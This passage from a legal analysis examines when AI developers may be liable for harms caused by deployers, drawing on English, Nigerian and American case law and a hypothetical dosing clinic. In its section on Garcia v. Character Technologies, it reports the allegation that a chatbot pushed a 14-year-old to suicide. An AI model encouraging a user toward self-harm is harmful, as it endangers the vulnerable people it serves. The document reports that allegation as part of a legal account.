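A&O Shearman doubts that the comparison is as strong as the taskforce suggests, because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. One knife can injure only a few people at a time, but a model like the one Anthropic reported in April 2026, which finds security flaws in every major operating system, could help one criminal attack thousands of organisations. The scale of possible harm is a good reason to expect more precautions before release, and in English law it affects what counts as reasonable care. It is a weaker argument that a duty exists, because a larger number of possible victims strengthens the objection about indeterminate claimants, and A&O Shearman itself expects that objection to keep such duties very rare. The firm adds that most established developers already build in extensive safeguards, which may show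 that they took enough care.

Hosted access is a better reason to distinguish the two products. A manufacturer's control over a knife ends when it sells the knife, whereas the developer of a hosted model can still stop supplying answers. The taskforce's exception for people with the power to prevent misuse would therefore apply to a hosting developer much more often than to a knife maker. If a developer learns that a service is dangerous and keeps supplying the answers, a claimant can also argue that the continued supply is an act, much as Jay treated Maran's sale as one.

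The power to stop supply is not enough to make a supplier responsible, though. An electricity company can disconnect a factory but owes nothing to people hurt by the factory's machines. The taskforce also referred to misuse that the developer *should* have prevented, which leaves open when it should. The developer's best reply is that it supplies a general service and cannot judge how each customer runs its business. That reply is convincing until the developer has specific information about one customer. The developer is then like the owner in Lord Goff's speech who knows that intruders keep lighting fires in his building, except that it has a simpler remedy, closing the account.

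The comparison with knives, or with the tanker, is much closer for open weights. The developer makes one decision, to publish the files, and cannot reverse it once others have copies. A claimant would have to show that publishing them was careless given what the developer knew at the time. She could argue that the developer should not have relied on safeguards that users may be able to remove by retraining the model. But she would still have to meet the taskforce's requirement of extreme circumstances, and most uses of a published model are harmless.

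An injury caused by a model's wrong answer also differs from the one in *Begum*. *Donoghue v Stevenson* was an awkward fit there because nothing was wrong with the tanker, and the danger lay in how the yard would dismantle it. When a model gives a wrong dose, the danger comes from the product itself. But Lord Atkin's statement of the principle in *Donoghue* concerned goods that the manufacturer meant to reach the consumer unchanged, with no reasonable possibility of anyone examining them on the way. A deployer that checks answers before sending them is carrying out that kind of examination, and the developer can rely on it unless the developer knows that nobody is checking.

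In a related medical example, the taskforce said that the maker of software that reads scans may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would find them hard to detect and that they would cause harm. Mandagere notes that the taskforce cited *Hollis v Dow Corning*, a 1995 Canadian case about a ruptured breast implant, to illustrate how liability may be split between a doctor and the supplier of a medical product. The manufacturer had not properly warned surgeons about the risk. The Supreme Court of Canada held that it could not avoid liability by arguing that the surgeon might not have passed a warning on to the patient. A court could reject the same argument from a developer that knows of a dangerous error in its model and does not tell any deployers.

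### When the model acts by itself

The taskforce is much less protective of developers where nobody misused the model. Pinsent Masons quotes the taskforce's opinion that a "developer and/or deployer" would very probably be liable for harm that an AI system caused while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would depend on the system's capabilities and autonomy, and on how closely someone supervised it or should have. The words "and/or" leave open which company would be liable. A deployer that gave the system a task and then left it unsupervised may be the more natural defendant, and the developer could argue that it did not control how much freedom the system had.

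For causation, the taskforce compared such a system to a child. If an adult carelessly leaves a child with matches and the child starts a fire, the adult is usually still responsible, even if the child acted deliberately. Mandagere explains that a developer could answer that a foundation model's output is always unpredictable to some degree, and that a judge may attribute that output to someone else's decision. The condition about "acts of the kind in question" limits that answer, because a developer that knows its model sometimes invents figures has foreseen that kind of error.

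Unpredictability helps a developer more on the question of breach. Mandagere notes that the claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it hard to predict how the system went wrong. He reports that a judge would probably look at the developer's training data and at how it tested the model's outputs. A developer that never tested its model on drug names could hardly claim that errors in drug names were unpredictable.

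### Stolen oil in the Niger Delta

Courts have considered a longer chain of wrongdoing in the Shell litigation, the sequel to *Okpabi*. Thieves in the Niger Delta cause spills when they break into pipelines and wells to steal crude oil. Some take the oil to makeshift refineries and dump the waste. In June 2025, Mrs Justice May ruled on how Nigerian law would treat these harms, after hearing from an expert on each side. English courts treat foreign law as a matter of evidence, so her conclusions were predictions of what the Nigerian Supreme Court would decide.

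For spills from pipelines, Nigeria's Oil Pipelines Act requires the operator to compensate people harmed by its neglect to "protect, maintain or repair" its equipment. May rejected Shell's argument that this covered natural damage such as corrosion but not damage by thieves. She held that theft or sabotage is not by itself a defence if the operator's neglect also contributed to the spill. The operator need not run a private police force, but it might have to pass on a tip about a planned break-in or fit equipment that gives warning of tampering, examples that an earlier English judge had suggested. She refused to define the duty more precisely before trial. For wells and other equipment outside the Act, she held that an operator could be liable in negligence for third parties' interference, and also in nuisance, which protects people's use of their land.

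May took a stricter view of the claims over pollution from illegal refineries. The experts agreed that a claim in trespass would fail. She rejected nuisance because the refiners, not Shell, were interfering with the claimants' land. She thought the Nigerian court would probably also reject a claim under *Rylands v Fletcher*, which imposes strict liability when something dangerous escapes from the defendant's land, because oil that thieves carry away in containers does not escape until the refiners spill it. She saw "very significant hurdles" for a claimant on the remaining claims, in negligence and under the pipelines statute, but would not rule them out without a trial.

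The dispute over negligence would matter to anyone suing a developer for what others did with its model. The claimants argued that polluting waste was a foreseeable result of leaving the oil unguarded. Shell's lawyers replied that a duty to guard wells against thieves protects people from spills at the wells, and that refinery waste is a different risk created by different criminals. Nigerian courts would probably first ask which risks the duty was meant to cover. The closest AI comparison would be a thief who steals a developer's model files and retrains the model to run frauds. The developer could argue that its duty to secure the files, if it had one, covered theft but not everything a thief might later do. This argument would be weaker if the developer had itself named fraud as the reason for keeping the files secure.

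A model sold to a customer differs from stolen oil because the developer chose to supply it. But the evidence in the case suggests that such claims will nearly always depend on carelessness. The claimants' own expert accepted that a manufacturer whose carelessness enables someone else to commit a nuisance faces at most a claim in negligence.

### The "all spills" case

The Shell claimants must also connect particular damage to particular failures, which is hard after many spills over several years. Solicitors Journal's *Alame v Shell* reports that the people of Bille put their case in two ways. The narrower version relies on 106 spills they have identified between 2011 and 2013. The wider one asks the court to infer that any remaining damage came from other spills that nobody recorded, because of the same systemic failures, including poor leak detection and record keeping.

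Shell objected that the claimants had earlier promised to identify specific spills, and that it could not properly defend itself against an undifferentiated claim. In 2026 Mrs Justice Lambert allowed the wider case to go ahead. She held that the claimants did not need permission to argue it, and that she would have given it if they had. The trial, due in May 2027, will examine each of the 106 known spills, and she thought this would give Shell enough evidence to contest the inference about the rest. The claim was also not "all or nothing", because findings on some kinds of spill could support liability even if others failed.

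Leigh Day's *High Court gives permission for trial of claims* (2026) presents this as an important precedent for pollution cases, but the firm represents the claimants. The ruling decides only what the claimants may argue, and they still have to persuade the trial judge to draw the inference.

Even so, the argument could help people injured by an AI service whose records are incomplete. Suppose hundreds of patients used a dosing service, tests showed that it regularly gave wrong doses of one drug, and the developer had deleted its logs. The patients could argue that a fault in the system probably caused their overdoses, without producing every message. They would face a problem that the people of Bille may not, because each patient might have got bad advice elsewhere, such as from a pharmacist or a different app. Lord Justice Males addressed a similar point in 2024, at an earlier stage of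 the Shell litigation. He said that being unable to trace the dumped waste might not defeat the claim if all of a refinery's oil came from Shell and the claimants proved a systemic failure to prevent theft. If the dosing service was built on one developer's model, tracing the model would at least be easy.

### Missing logs and several causes

English courts can count missing records in a claimant's favour, as the taskforce points out. This follows *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company*, a 2010 case about a seaman's hearing loss in which the employer had not measured the noise on its ships. Mandagere explains that the rule applies where the defendant's own breach of duty has made the claim hard to prove. The taskforce suggests applying it where an application developer should have recorded certain inputs and did not. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a foundation model developer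 that had promised by contract to keep no records, because a judge would first have to find that the developer should have kept them.

Experts may be able to fill some gaps by experiment, for example by running the same questions through the system with and without a safeguard. They would need the version of the model that was in use, which a developer offering hosted access may have retired by the time of the trial. If the weights are open, copies of the published files are likely to survive, but the claimant would also need the deployer's changes to them.

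Sometimes even complete records would not show what happened. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos while working for several employers, and scientists could not identify whose asbestos had caused their cancer. The House of Lords allowed them to succeed by showing that each employer had materially increased the risk. The taskforce thinks the opacity of AI might lead a judge to reason similarly, although A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied this approach outside personal injury. That limit would not affect patients, whose claims are for personal injury. But the exception is narrow, and they would have to convince a judge that the cause was scientifically impossible to prove and that the problem was not just poor evidence.

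Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the taskforce's new section on material contribution, which is a separate rule. It can apply when several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single injury, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. A claimant can then succeed by proving that a defendant's breach materially contributed to the damage. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why this rule should not apply to AI.

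May found that a Nigerian court dealing with several possible causes would first look for the "most responsible cause", and would turn to English principles only if it could not identify one. If the deployer were in Nigeria, that approach would often favour the developer, because the business that ran the service and skipped the checks would usually look more responsible than the company that supplied the model.

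### The clinic example: danger and causation

The source-of-danger argument does little to help the patient before the complaints arrive. The developer has sold a general-purpose model to a lawful business and forbidden unchecked advice on doses. It may foresee that some customers will break the rule, but a knife maker can also foresee that some buyers will misuse its knives. The case would therefore be closer to *Kalma* than to *Begum*.

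The two complaints give the developer knowledge of one particular service. If they showed that the Kenyan company was sending out doses without any clinician's check, the developer's rule would resemble the safe-demolition clause in Maran's contract, a promise that the seller had reason to know the buyer was ignoring. The developer could also no longer argue that it was reasonable to rely on the clinician to catch errors. If the complaints showed only that one clinician had approved a wrong dose, the developer's reliance on the check would still be reasonable, at least at first.

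Males distinguished *Begum* from ordinary carelessness on the basis that injury was certain. Even in the worse case for the developer, two complaints do not prove certainty, so the claimant would have to ask a judge to accept serious risk instead. Her best argument would be that the developer was still supplying answers every day and could stop at any time, whereas Maran had parted with the ship nearly seven months before the accident. That would be a reasonable but untested extension of the case.

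The developer would probably argue that the Kenyan company's failure to check was the real cause. But the complaints had warned about that failure, so it would be odd to treat it as an unexpected event that relieved the developer of responsibility. The company was also careless rather than malicious, so the taskforce's remarks about bad actors do not fit it well.

The developer also argues that a suspended company would have moved to a rival's model, an argument that resembles Maran's point about other ships. It is weaker here in one respect because models make different mistakes, whereas every tanker broken up on that beach was dangerous in much the same way. A rival's model might well have given the patient the right dose. The developer's argument would be much stronger if both models had the same error, or if the company had copied the wrong dose from its own price list.

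She would probably not need the special rules on causation. The wrong dose would not have reached her if the developer had suspended the service or the company had checked the message, so each failure passes the ordinary test. Material contribution would help if she had taken wrong advice from several services and nobody could say which one caused her overdose. Missing logs would be a bigger practical problem. The message may survive on her phone, but the instructions that the Kenyan company gave the model would be on the companies' computers. If the service had told her to confirm the dose with a nurse and she had not, a judge could reduce her compensation because of her own carelessness, though Pinsent Masons quotes the taskforce as saying that this defence can never defeat a claim entirely.

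In the subsidiary variant, common ownership adds little to the source-of-danger argument, though it might make it easier to prove what the developer knew. In the open-weights variant, she would have to argue that the developer was careless to publish the model at all, or to publish it without warning about dosing errors it had already found. The complaints came after publication, when the developer could no longer withdraw the files, so they would help her show only that it should have sent a warning and that the Kenyan company would have acted on it.

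## Knowingly helping a foreign wrongdoer under American law

Many leading AI developers are American, so someone injured by a deployer abroad may have to sue in the United States. American judges have not developed an equivalent of *Vedanta*. In the main recent cases about harm abroad, claimants accused companies of knowingly helping the wrongdoer, which is usually harder to prove than carelessness.

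### Parent companies and the Alien Tort Statute

The leading American decision on parent companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The federal government sued CPC International for the cost of cleaning up waste from a chemical plant that had belonged to CPC's defunct subsidiary, Ott Chemical. The claim relied on CERCLA, a statute that makes those who owned or operated a polluted site pay for the clean-up. Cannon and Michaels (2003), in *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript*, describe the two ways such a claim can reach a parent. A judge may disregard the subsidiary's separate legal personality, which American lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, or may find that the parent operated the site itself.

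Whether the parent was an operator depends on its relationship with the site, not its general relationship with the subsidiary (Reed Smith, 1998). The parent must have managed or directed work specifically related to pollution, such as waste disposal. Monitoring the subsidiary's performance, supervising its budget and setting general policies are not enough. The Court also presumed that directors who sit on both boards act for the subsidiary when they do its business. But there was some evidence that a CPC manager with no post at the subsidiary had dealt with the plant's toxic waste, so the Court sent the case back for further consideration.

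*Vedanta* also focuses on the activity that caused the harm. But the English judges left more room for claimants, because Lord Briggs refused to rule out a duty based on group policies and Lady Justice Arden refused to disregard a parent's approval of spending.

*Bestfoods* was about an American site and a clean-up statute. People injured abroad mostly turned to the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which allows federal courts to hear foreigners' claims for wrongs that violate international law. Lawyers seldom used it until 1980, when an appeal court allowed a claim for torture abroad. They later used it against multinational companies, but had to allege violations such as torture or forced labour, because carelessness about a mine's waste does not by itself break international law.

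The U.S. Supreme Court gradually closed this route. In 2013, in *Kiobel*, a case Nigerians brought against Shell's parent, it barred claims over violations outside the United States. In 2018 it barred claims against foreign corporations. In 2021, in a case about child labour on cocoa farms, it held that general corporate activity in America did not make a claim domestic. Few claimants won a final judgment, though many more settled, some for millions of dollars. American judges therefore spent these decades deciding whether foreign claimants could sue at all, and rarely had to decide when a parent owes them a duty of care.

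### Social media and a nightclub attack

In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, which owns YouTube, under a 2016 statute that makes anyone who "aids and abets" an act of international terrorism liable to its American victims. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had not done enough to remove the group.

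The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). It took the test for aiding and abetting from *Halberstam v Welch*, a 1983 case about a woman who had kept the books for a burglar. She was liable when he killed a man during a break-in. Under that test:

1. The person who received the help must have committed a wrong that injured somebody.
2. The helper must have been generally aware of its part in an illegal or wrongful activity.
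3. The helper must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

A claimant with weak evidence of knowledge needs stronger evidence of assistance, and vice versa. The family satisfied the first two requirements but failed the third, because the companies had not encouraged ISIS or treated it differently from their billions of other users. Their recommendation software matched ISIS videos with likely viewers just as it matched other videos. Nobody alleged that the attacker had planned the shooting on their platforms.

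Most of the family's complaint was that the companies had failed to act. The Court noted that the family had identified no duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using a service for illegal purposes. Even if such a duty existed, breaking it would not amount to knowing and substantial help with this attack. This passage is the biggest obstacle to treating an AI developer as an accomplice because it ignored complaints.

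The family also alleged, more specifically, that Google had reviewed and approved ISIS videos for a scheme that shared advertising revenue. This allegation failed because the family could not say how much money was involved, how many accounts Google had approved or what the videos contained. With those details, it would have come closer to showing that Google dealt specially with ISIS.

A case against drug and medical equipment companies shows what a special dealing can look like. The D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, considered claims that the companies had paid cash bribes and supplied extra, off-the-books goods to Iraq's health ministry while a terrorist militia controlled it. The court allowed the claims to continue after *Taamneh*, describing the alleged help as ["unusual, corrupt, and plentiful"]. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia then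 relied on the D.C. Circuit's decision to dismiss a claim that two cryptocurrency companies had aided the October 7 attacks on Israel. It held that knowing in general that help is reaching a terrorist group is not enough.

### Cobalt from Congolese mines

Apple, Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla were the buyers sued in *John Doe 1 v. Apple Inc*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2024. The claimants were former child miners from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and relatives and others representing miners who had died or were still children. One had started work as a surface digger at nine. At fifteen, he fell into a tunnel and broke his back while carrying sacks of rock for a subsidiary of the mining group Glencore. The claimants relied on a federal trafficking law under which a company is liable if it knowingly benefits from "participation in a venture" that it knew, or should have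 known, used forced labour.

The "should have known" standard is easier to meet than the one in *Taamneh*, so the case depended mainly on participation. The judges held that the companies had not participated in a venture with their suppliers. They were ordinary buyers who owned no part of the suppliers and did not share their profits or risks. The claimants pointed to an audit Apple had commissioned, an industry alliance that suppliers had to join, and a model mine that some of the companies had funded. The court found that none of these gave the buyers control, and that the right to stop buying did not either, at least without facts about how much of the suppliers' cobalt the five companies took.

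The claimants also alleged negligent supervision, but on appeal they based that claim entirely on the supposed venture, so it failed too. The court therefore did not consider whether the audit and the other programmes could have created a duty of care, as the workers' lawyers in the English case argued about Dyson's.

The judges contrasted the cobalt case with *G.G. v Salesforce*, in which another appeal court allowed a claim against a software company in 2023. Salesforce had allegedly supplied Backpage, a website that hosted prostitution advertisements, with software, direct support and specific advice on growing its business. An AI developer that helps a customer build its service looks more like Salesforce, while one that only sells access on standard terms is closer to the cobalt buyers, who bought the metal through several intermediaries.

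The cobalt claimants at least knew which companies ran the mines where they were hurt. In a similar case about cocoa, the trial judge dismissed former child workers' claims because they could not connect the defendants to any particular plantation, and the D.C. Circuit (2025) upheld the dismissal.

### Guns that reach the cartels

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers for supplying dealers who, it alleged, sold weapons to traffickers for the drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products, with an exception for companies that knowingly break the laws on selling or marketing guns. Mexico invoked the exception, alleging that the manufacturers had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in June 2025.

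*S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of Justice Kagan's opinion. She explained that an accomplice normally helps with a specific wrong. Someone can aid a whole category of crimes, but only through help that is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Failing to act is rarely enough without a separate duty to act. A merchant who sells ordinary goods is not an accomplice merely because it knows some customers will misuse them.

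Her example of a seller who went too far came from a 1943 decision about Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a small-town doctor. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year, but the pharmacy sold this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

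Mexico alleged nothing like this and did not name the dealers. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, not directly to dealers, and by Mexico's own account they sold to everyone on equal terms. The Court accepted that the manufacturers knew some dealers broke the law and could have done more to find those dealers, but that was little more than the family had alleged against Twitter.

An AI developer usually lacks one of these defences because it often sells access directly to the deployer, so it knows the customer's name and can link complaints to an account. A developer whose model reaches deployers through a cloud company or another reseller would be closer to the gun makers' position. The decision is also narrow. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that the gun industry can still face some claims. The statute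 ruled out an ordinary negligence claim, so the Court did not have to consider whether the manufacturers had been careless. The statute protects only that industry, so an AI developer could not rely on it.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The claim against Cisco, the American network equipment company, involved much more deliberate help. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, alleged that the Chinese authorities had used a Cisco surveillance system to identify, arrest and torture them. Justice Sotomayor described their allegations in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). The authorities allegedly wanted a nationwide system, known as the Golden Shield, to track believers online, but Chinese engineers could not build it. Cisco's executives allegedly met Chinese officials and supported the aims of the campaign against Falun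 Gong, and the company's marketing promised to tailor the technology to those aims. Engineers in California then allegedly designed the system and kept upgrading it.

If these allegations were true, Cisco was not an indifferent supplier, but the Court did not decide that question. On 23 June 2026 it held, by six votes to three, that judges may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, and so the statute does not allow liability for aiding and abetting. Justice Barrett's main reasons were that only Congress should create such claims and that they interfere with foreign policy. The majority left in place claims for three wrongs that eighteenth-century lawyers recognised: piracy, violating a promise of safe passage and infringing the rights of ambassadors.

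One claimant had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the act does not cover people who only aid and abet torture. The Court sent the case back to the Court of Appeals in July, with instructions to follow its opinion.

The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling did not settle whether an accomplice to a violation of international law must want the violation to happen or need only know about it, a question that matters for developers. Appeal judges had disagreed on this, and the Court had declined to consider it when it took the case. The ruling leaves the question with little practical importance under the 1789 statute.

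*Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, concludes that the decision largely removes the risk of such suits in federal courts. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief supporting the claimants, goes further in his 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, arguing that American technology companies are now free to assist repression in other countries. That is a fair description of the ruling's effect under the two statutes, but the decision does not concern ordinary claims under state law, such as negligence or battery. If a developer adapted its model to help a foreign police force find members of a banned religion, the victims would now have to rely on those claims or on some other statute.

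### Google and the Character.AI chatbot

The closest AI case tested how far up the supply chain liability can go, though it did not involve a foreign deployer. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that a chatbot had pushed him to do it. She also sued Google, which had employed the company's two founders and rehired them in 2024, and Google's parent, Alphabet.

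In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* to continue. According to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025), she dismissed the claims against Alphabet, the parent company, but Google, the upstream supplier, still had to face claims for wrongful death, negligence and product liability.

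One of Garcia's two arguments about Google was that it had made a component of the app. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the judge relied on allegations that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and provided technical infrastructure essential to running it. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google replied that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it.

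Garcia also argued that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies by providing cloud services. The judge thought it plausible that Google actually knew the app was defective, partly because of a concern that allegedly existed inside Google in 2021. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge could not yet consider whether Google or Character Technologies had dealt with that concern, so later evidence might have defeated the inference.

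Google asked for permission to appeal early. Two technology industry groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), supported the request, arguing that the ruling on cloud services conflicted with *Taamneh*. Their objection is a good one if Google merely rented computers to Character Technologies on the same terms as its other customers. It is weaker if Google also helped design the app, because that help would be specific to one customer.

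No appeal court decided the point. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). It reports that the judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the companies also agreed to settle related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms the court papers did not disclose. The 2025 order is therefore a trial judge's ruling on unproved allegations, much like the English rulings that a claim may go ahead.

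### Intervention or participation

An English judge applying *Vedanta* asks what the company did about the activity that caused the harm, and its motives hardly matter. A parent that sincerely tries to prevent pollution can be liable if it supervises the work badly. An American judge deciding whether a company was an accomplice asks what it knew about a particular wrong and whether it acted to help that wrong succeed. A well-meaning but incompetent supervisor will almost never count as an accomplice under that test.

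Regular audits may help to create a duty under the third route in *Okpabi*, but the D.C. Circuit did not accept Apple's audit as evidence of control, let alone of a shared venture. A supplier that never supervised anyone could still be an accomplice if it gave a known criminal special discounts to increase its sales to him.

Accomplice claims are hard to win in England too, as the claimants in *Kalma* found, so the American cases don't show that American law simply protects suppliers more. The American claimants relied on accomplice or venture claims partly because statutes steered them that way, and none of their cases settled whether a supplier of technology owes a duty of care to its customers' users. That is mainly a question for state negligence law, which Ramakrishnan argues should be the main basis of liability for foundation model developers.

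### The clinic example with an American developer

Even if an American developer had supplied the Kenyan company, it is far from certain that an American court would hear the patient's claim under American law. If it did, a claim that the developer aided and abetted the company would probably fail. The company was careless, but nobody intended the patient to take a wrong dose, so there was no wrongful plan for the developer to join. The claim would be stronger if the company were deliberately using the service to sell prescription drugs illegally and the developer knew it.

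Some facts would still be better for her than those in the American cases. She can name the deployer, and the developer sold to it directly, whereas Mexico could not name the dealers. The two complaints gave the developer specific knowledge, rather like the warnings to Direct Sales. But Direct Sales responded to its warnings by pushing more morphine, while the developer did nothing for six weeks. *Taamneh* makes it very difficult to treat that inaction as assistance. The patient could argue that the developer was not passive, because its own model wrote the dangerous message, whereas Twitter only carried other people's words. That is a real difference, but it does not show that the developer wanted the message to cause harm.

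The case would change most if, after the complaints, the developer's staff had given this company tailored help that other customers did not get. They might have adapted the model to Kenyan drug names, offered the company a discount for sending more traffic, or said it could ignore the rule about clinicians.

Her better claim would be negligence, which does not require proof that the developer wanted anything to go wrong. The complaints would help her much more there, though she would still have to establish a duty. Ramakrishnan proposes a change that could help her prove carelessness. He would let the jury decide the case without further evidence of what the developer did wrong if the model clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safe performance. The developer could answer that the error came from the Kenyan company's instructions, not the model.

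She could also follow *Garcia* and argue that the model was a defective component of the medicines service. *Garcia* gives her some support if the developer's engineers helped build the service. If they did not, she would have to show that the model itself was defective, and the developer might object that a wrong answer is information, not a product.

In the subsidiary variant, *Bestfoods* would suggest asking whether the developer's own staff had run the dosing service, and a group-wide usage policy would add little to the case for liability. In the open-weights variant, an accomplice claim would almost certainly fail, since the developer offered the same files to everyone and gave the Kenyan company no further help after the complaints arrived.

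## Which court hears the claim and which law it applies

A claim that looks strong on its facts can still fail because of the court chosen or the law that court applies. An injured person has to choose a court before any judge can consider whether a developer owed a duty, and the judge may then apply another country's law, as English judges often do. Vedanta would have gone to trial in London under Zambian law, and Mrs Justice O'Farrell decided the Fundão dam claim under Brazilian law.

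### Adding a foreign company to an English case

Anyone, from any country, can sue an English company in England by serving the claim at its office. To sue a foreign company there, a claimant usually needs the court's permission and must fit the case within one of the "gateways" in the court rules. The important one here covers a foreign company that is a "necessary or proper party" to a claim against somebody else. The claimant sues the English company, which lawyers call the anchor defendant, and then asks to add the foreign one. In Vedanta the London parent was the anchor and Konkola, the Zambian mining company, was the foreign defendant. Lord Briggs listed what the villagers had to establish:

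1. The claim against the anchor defendant raises a real issue to be tried.
2. It is reasonable for the English court to try that issue.
3. The foreign company is a necessary or proper party to the claim.
4. The claim against the foreign company has a real prospect of success.
5. England is the proper place for the combined claims or, if it is not, a trial in the foreign court would carry a real risk of denying the claimants substantial justice.

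If the claim against the anchor defendant is hopeless, the claim against the foreign company cannot proceed in England either. Vedanta also argued that the villagers were abusing European law by suing it only so that they could sue Konkola in England. The High Court judge accepted that this was a substantial reason for suing Vedanta, but rejected the argument because the villagers also wanted a judgment against a company that could pay.

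Lord Briggs found the proper place for trial the hardest question in the appeal. Nearly every factor favoured Zambia. The pollution happened there, the mine operated under a Zambian licence, and Zambian law applied. Many of the villagers spoke only a local dialect, and Konkola's witnesses, who far outnumbered Vedanta's, all lived in Zambia. Some of Vedanta's documents were in England, but Lord Briggs gave this little weight because documents are easy to scan and send.

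The High Court judge had kept the case in England to avoid trials of the same events in both England and Zambia, which he called "unthinkable". Lord Briggs disagreed, because Vedanta had offered to accept the authority of the Zambian courts and the villagers could have sued both companies there. The risk of inconsistent judgments came from their own decision to sue Vedanta in London, so it could not decide the question in their favour. On these factors alone, he would have held that England was not the proper place.

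The villagers kept their case in England because of the exception for substantial justice. They were among the poorest people in a very poor country and could not get legal aid, and Zambian law banned no-win, no-fee agreements. Some lawyers might have taken the case for a small deposit, but the High Court judge found that they lacked the staff and experience to fight a large environmental claim against a stubborn opponent. He did not criticize the independence or competence of Zambian judges, but Zambia's Attorney General still intervened in support of the companies. The Supreme Court left the judge's finding in place.

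English judges have repeatedly said that a claimant's lack of funding to sue abroad justifies keeping a case in England only in exceptional circumstances. But the House of Lords has made that exception for a man who blamed his illness on a Namibian uranium mine, and for South Africans exposed to asbestos. Very poor people with complicated claims have met the test more often than the word "exceptional" suggests.

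### Brexit and the Dyson appeal

When the Zambian villagers sued, European rules let them bring a claim against an English company in England, and English judges could not refuse to hear it on the ground that another country's courts were more suitable. The EU's Court of Justice had decided this in 2005 in *Owusu v Jackson*. Andrew Owusu, who lived in England, was paralysed in a diving accident on holiday in Jamaica. He sued the man who had rented him his holiday villa, who also lived in England, and several Jamaican companies. Although most of the evidence was in Jamaica, the Court of Justice ruled that the English courts had to hear the claim against the English defendant.

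The ruling stopped English judges from using forum non conveniens in such cases. This doctrine lets a court decline a case because another country's court is clearly more suitable. English judges regained that power for claims begun after 2020, when the European rules ceased to apply in Britain. Lord Briggs thought it obvious that, with this power, the High Court judge in Vedanta would have sent the claims against both companies to Zambia if the villagers could have obtained justice there.

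The workers at Dyson's Malaysian suppliers sued in 2022, so Dyson could use the revived doctrine, and Dyson won at first. The law firm Debevoise (2023) noted that the High Court had treated Malaysia as the dispute's "centre of gravity", which went against a recent trend of decisions in favour of claimants.

The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in December 2024 in *Dhan Kumar Limbu & Ors v Dyson Technology Limited & Ors*. Lord Justice Popplewell (2024) explained that a defendant served in England must show that another country's court is clearly more suitable, while a claimant who wants to bring in a foreign defendant must show that England is clearly the suitable place. When a case involves both kinds of defendant, the judge looks for one court that can try the whole dispute and gives more weight to the main defendant, which here was Dyson's English business. The workers had added its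 Malaysian sister company only after Dyson's solicitors said that company was responsible for suppliers' standards.

Popplewell found that the High Court judge had ignored where the English companies were based, although a company can reasonably expect to be sued in its home courts. The judge had also focused mainly on where the abuse took place when deciding the case's centre of gravity. The trial would probably concern what Dyson's managers in England had known and done, since Dyson had done little in its correspondence to dispute the abuse itself. Dyson had itself sued a broadcaster in London over a television programme about the same events, though it dropped that case before the appeal.

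The dispute over how the workers would fund a claim in Malaysia decided the appeal. They could not afford to sue there. Local lawyers might act for an initial fee of about £200 but would not pay for interpreters, transcripts and experts, so Dyson had promised to cover some of the workers' expenses. After counting those promises, the High Court judge found a shortfall of only £328 and expected charities to cover it.

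Popplewell knew of no precedent for such promises and thought them unworkable. Dyson would be paying the workers suing it while taking every lawful step to defeat them, and could dispute each bill as unreasonable or unnecessary. The workers had no money to contest those disputes, and might have had to reveal confidential legal advice to do so. The promises also covered only the claims as the workers had first written them, before they had seen Dyson's files. Without workable funding, the workers could not bring the case in Malaysia, or at least faced a serious risk of being unable to.

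Some commentators had called the 2023 decision a "Brexit Dividend" for defendants. The appeal judgment makes it harder for a company managed in England to argue that a dispute about that management belongs abroad. But it did not end forum non conveniens in human rights and environmental cases in England, a possibility raised in EAPIL Blog's *Limbu v Dyson* (2025). The Court of Appeal applied the doctrine, and it might have reached a different result if the workers had been able to pay for a case in Malaysia, since Malaysian law applied and raised a new question about the duty of care.

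### European and American courts

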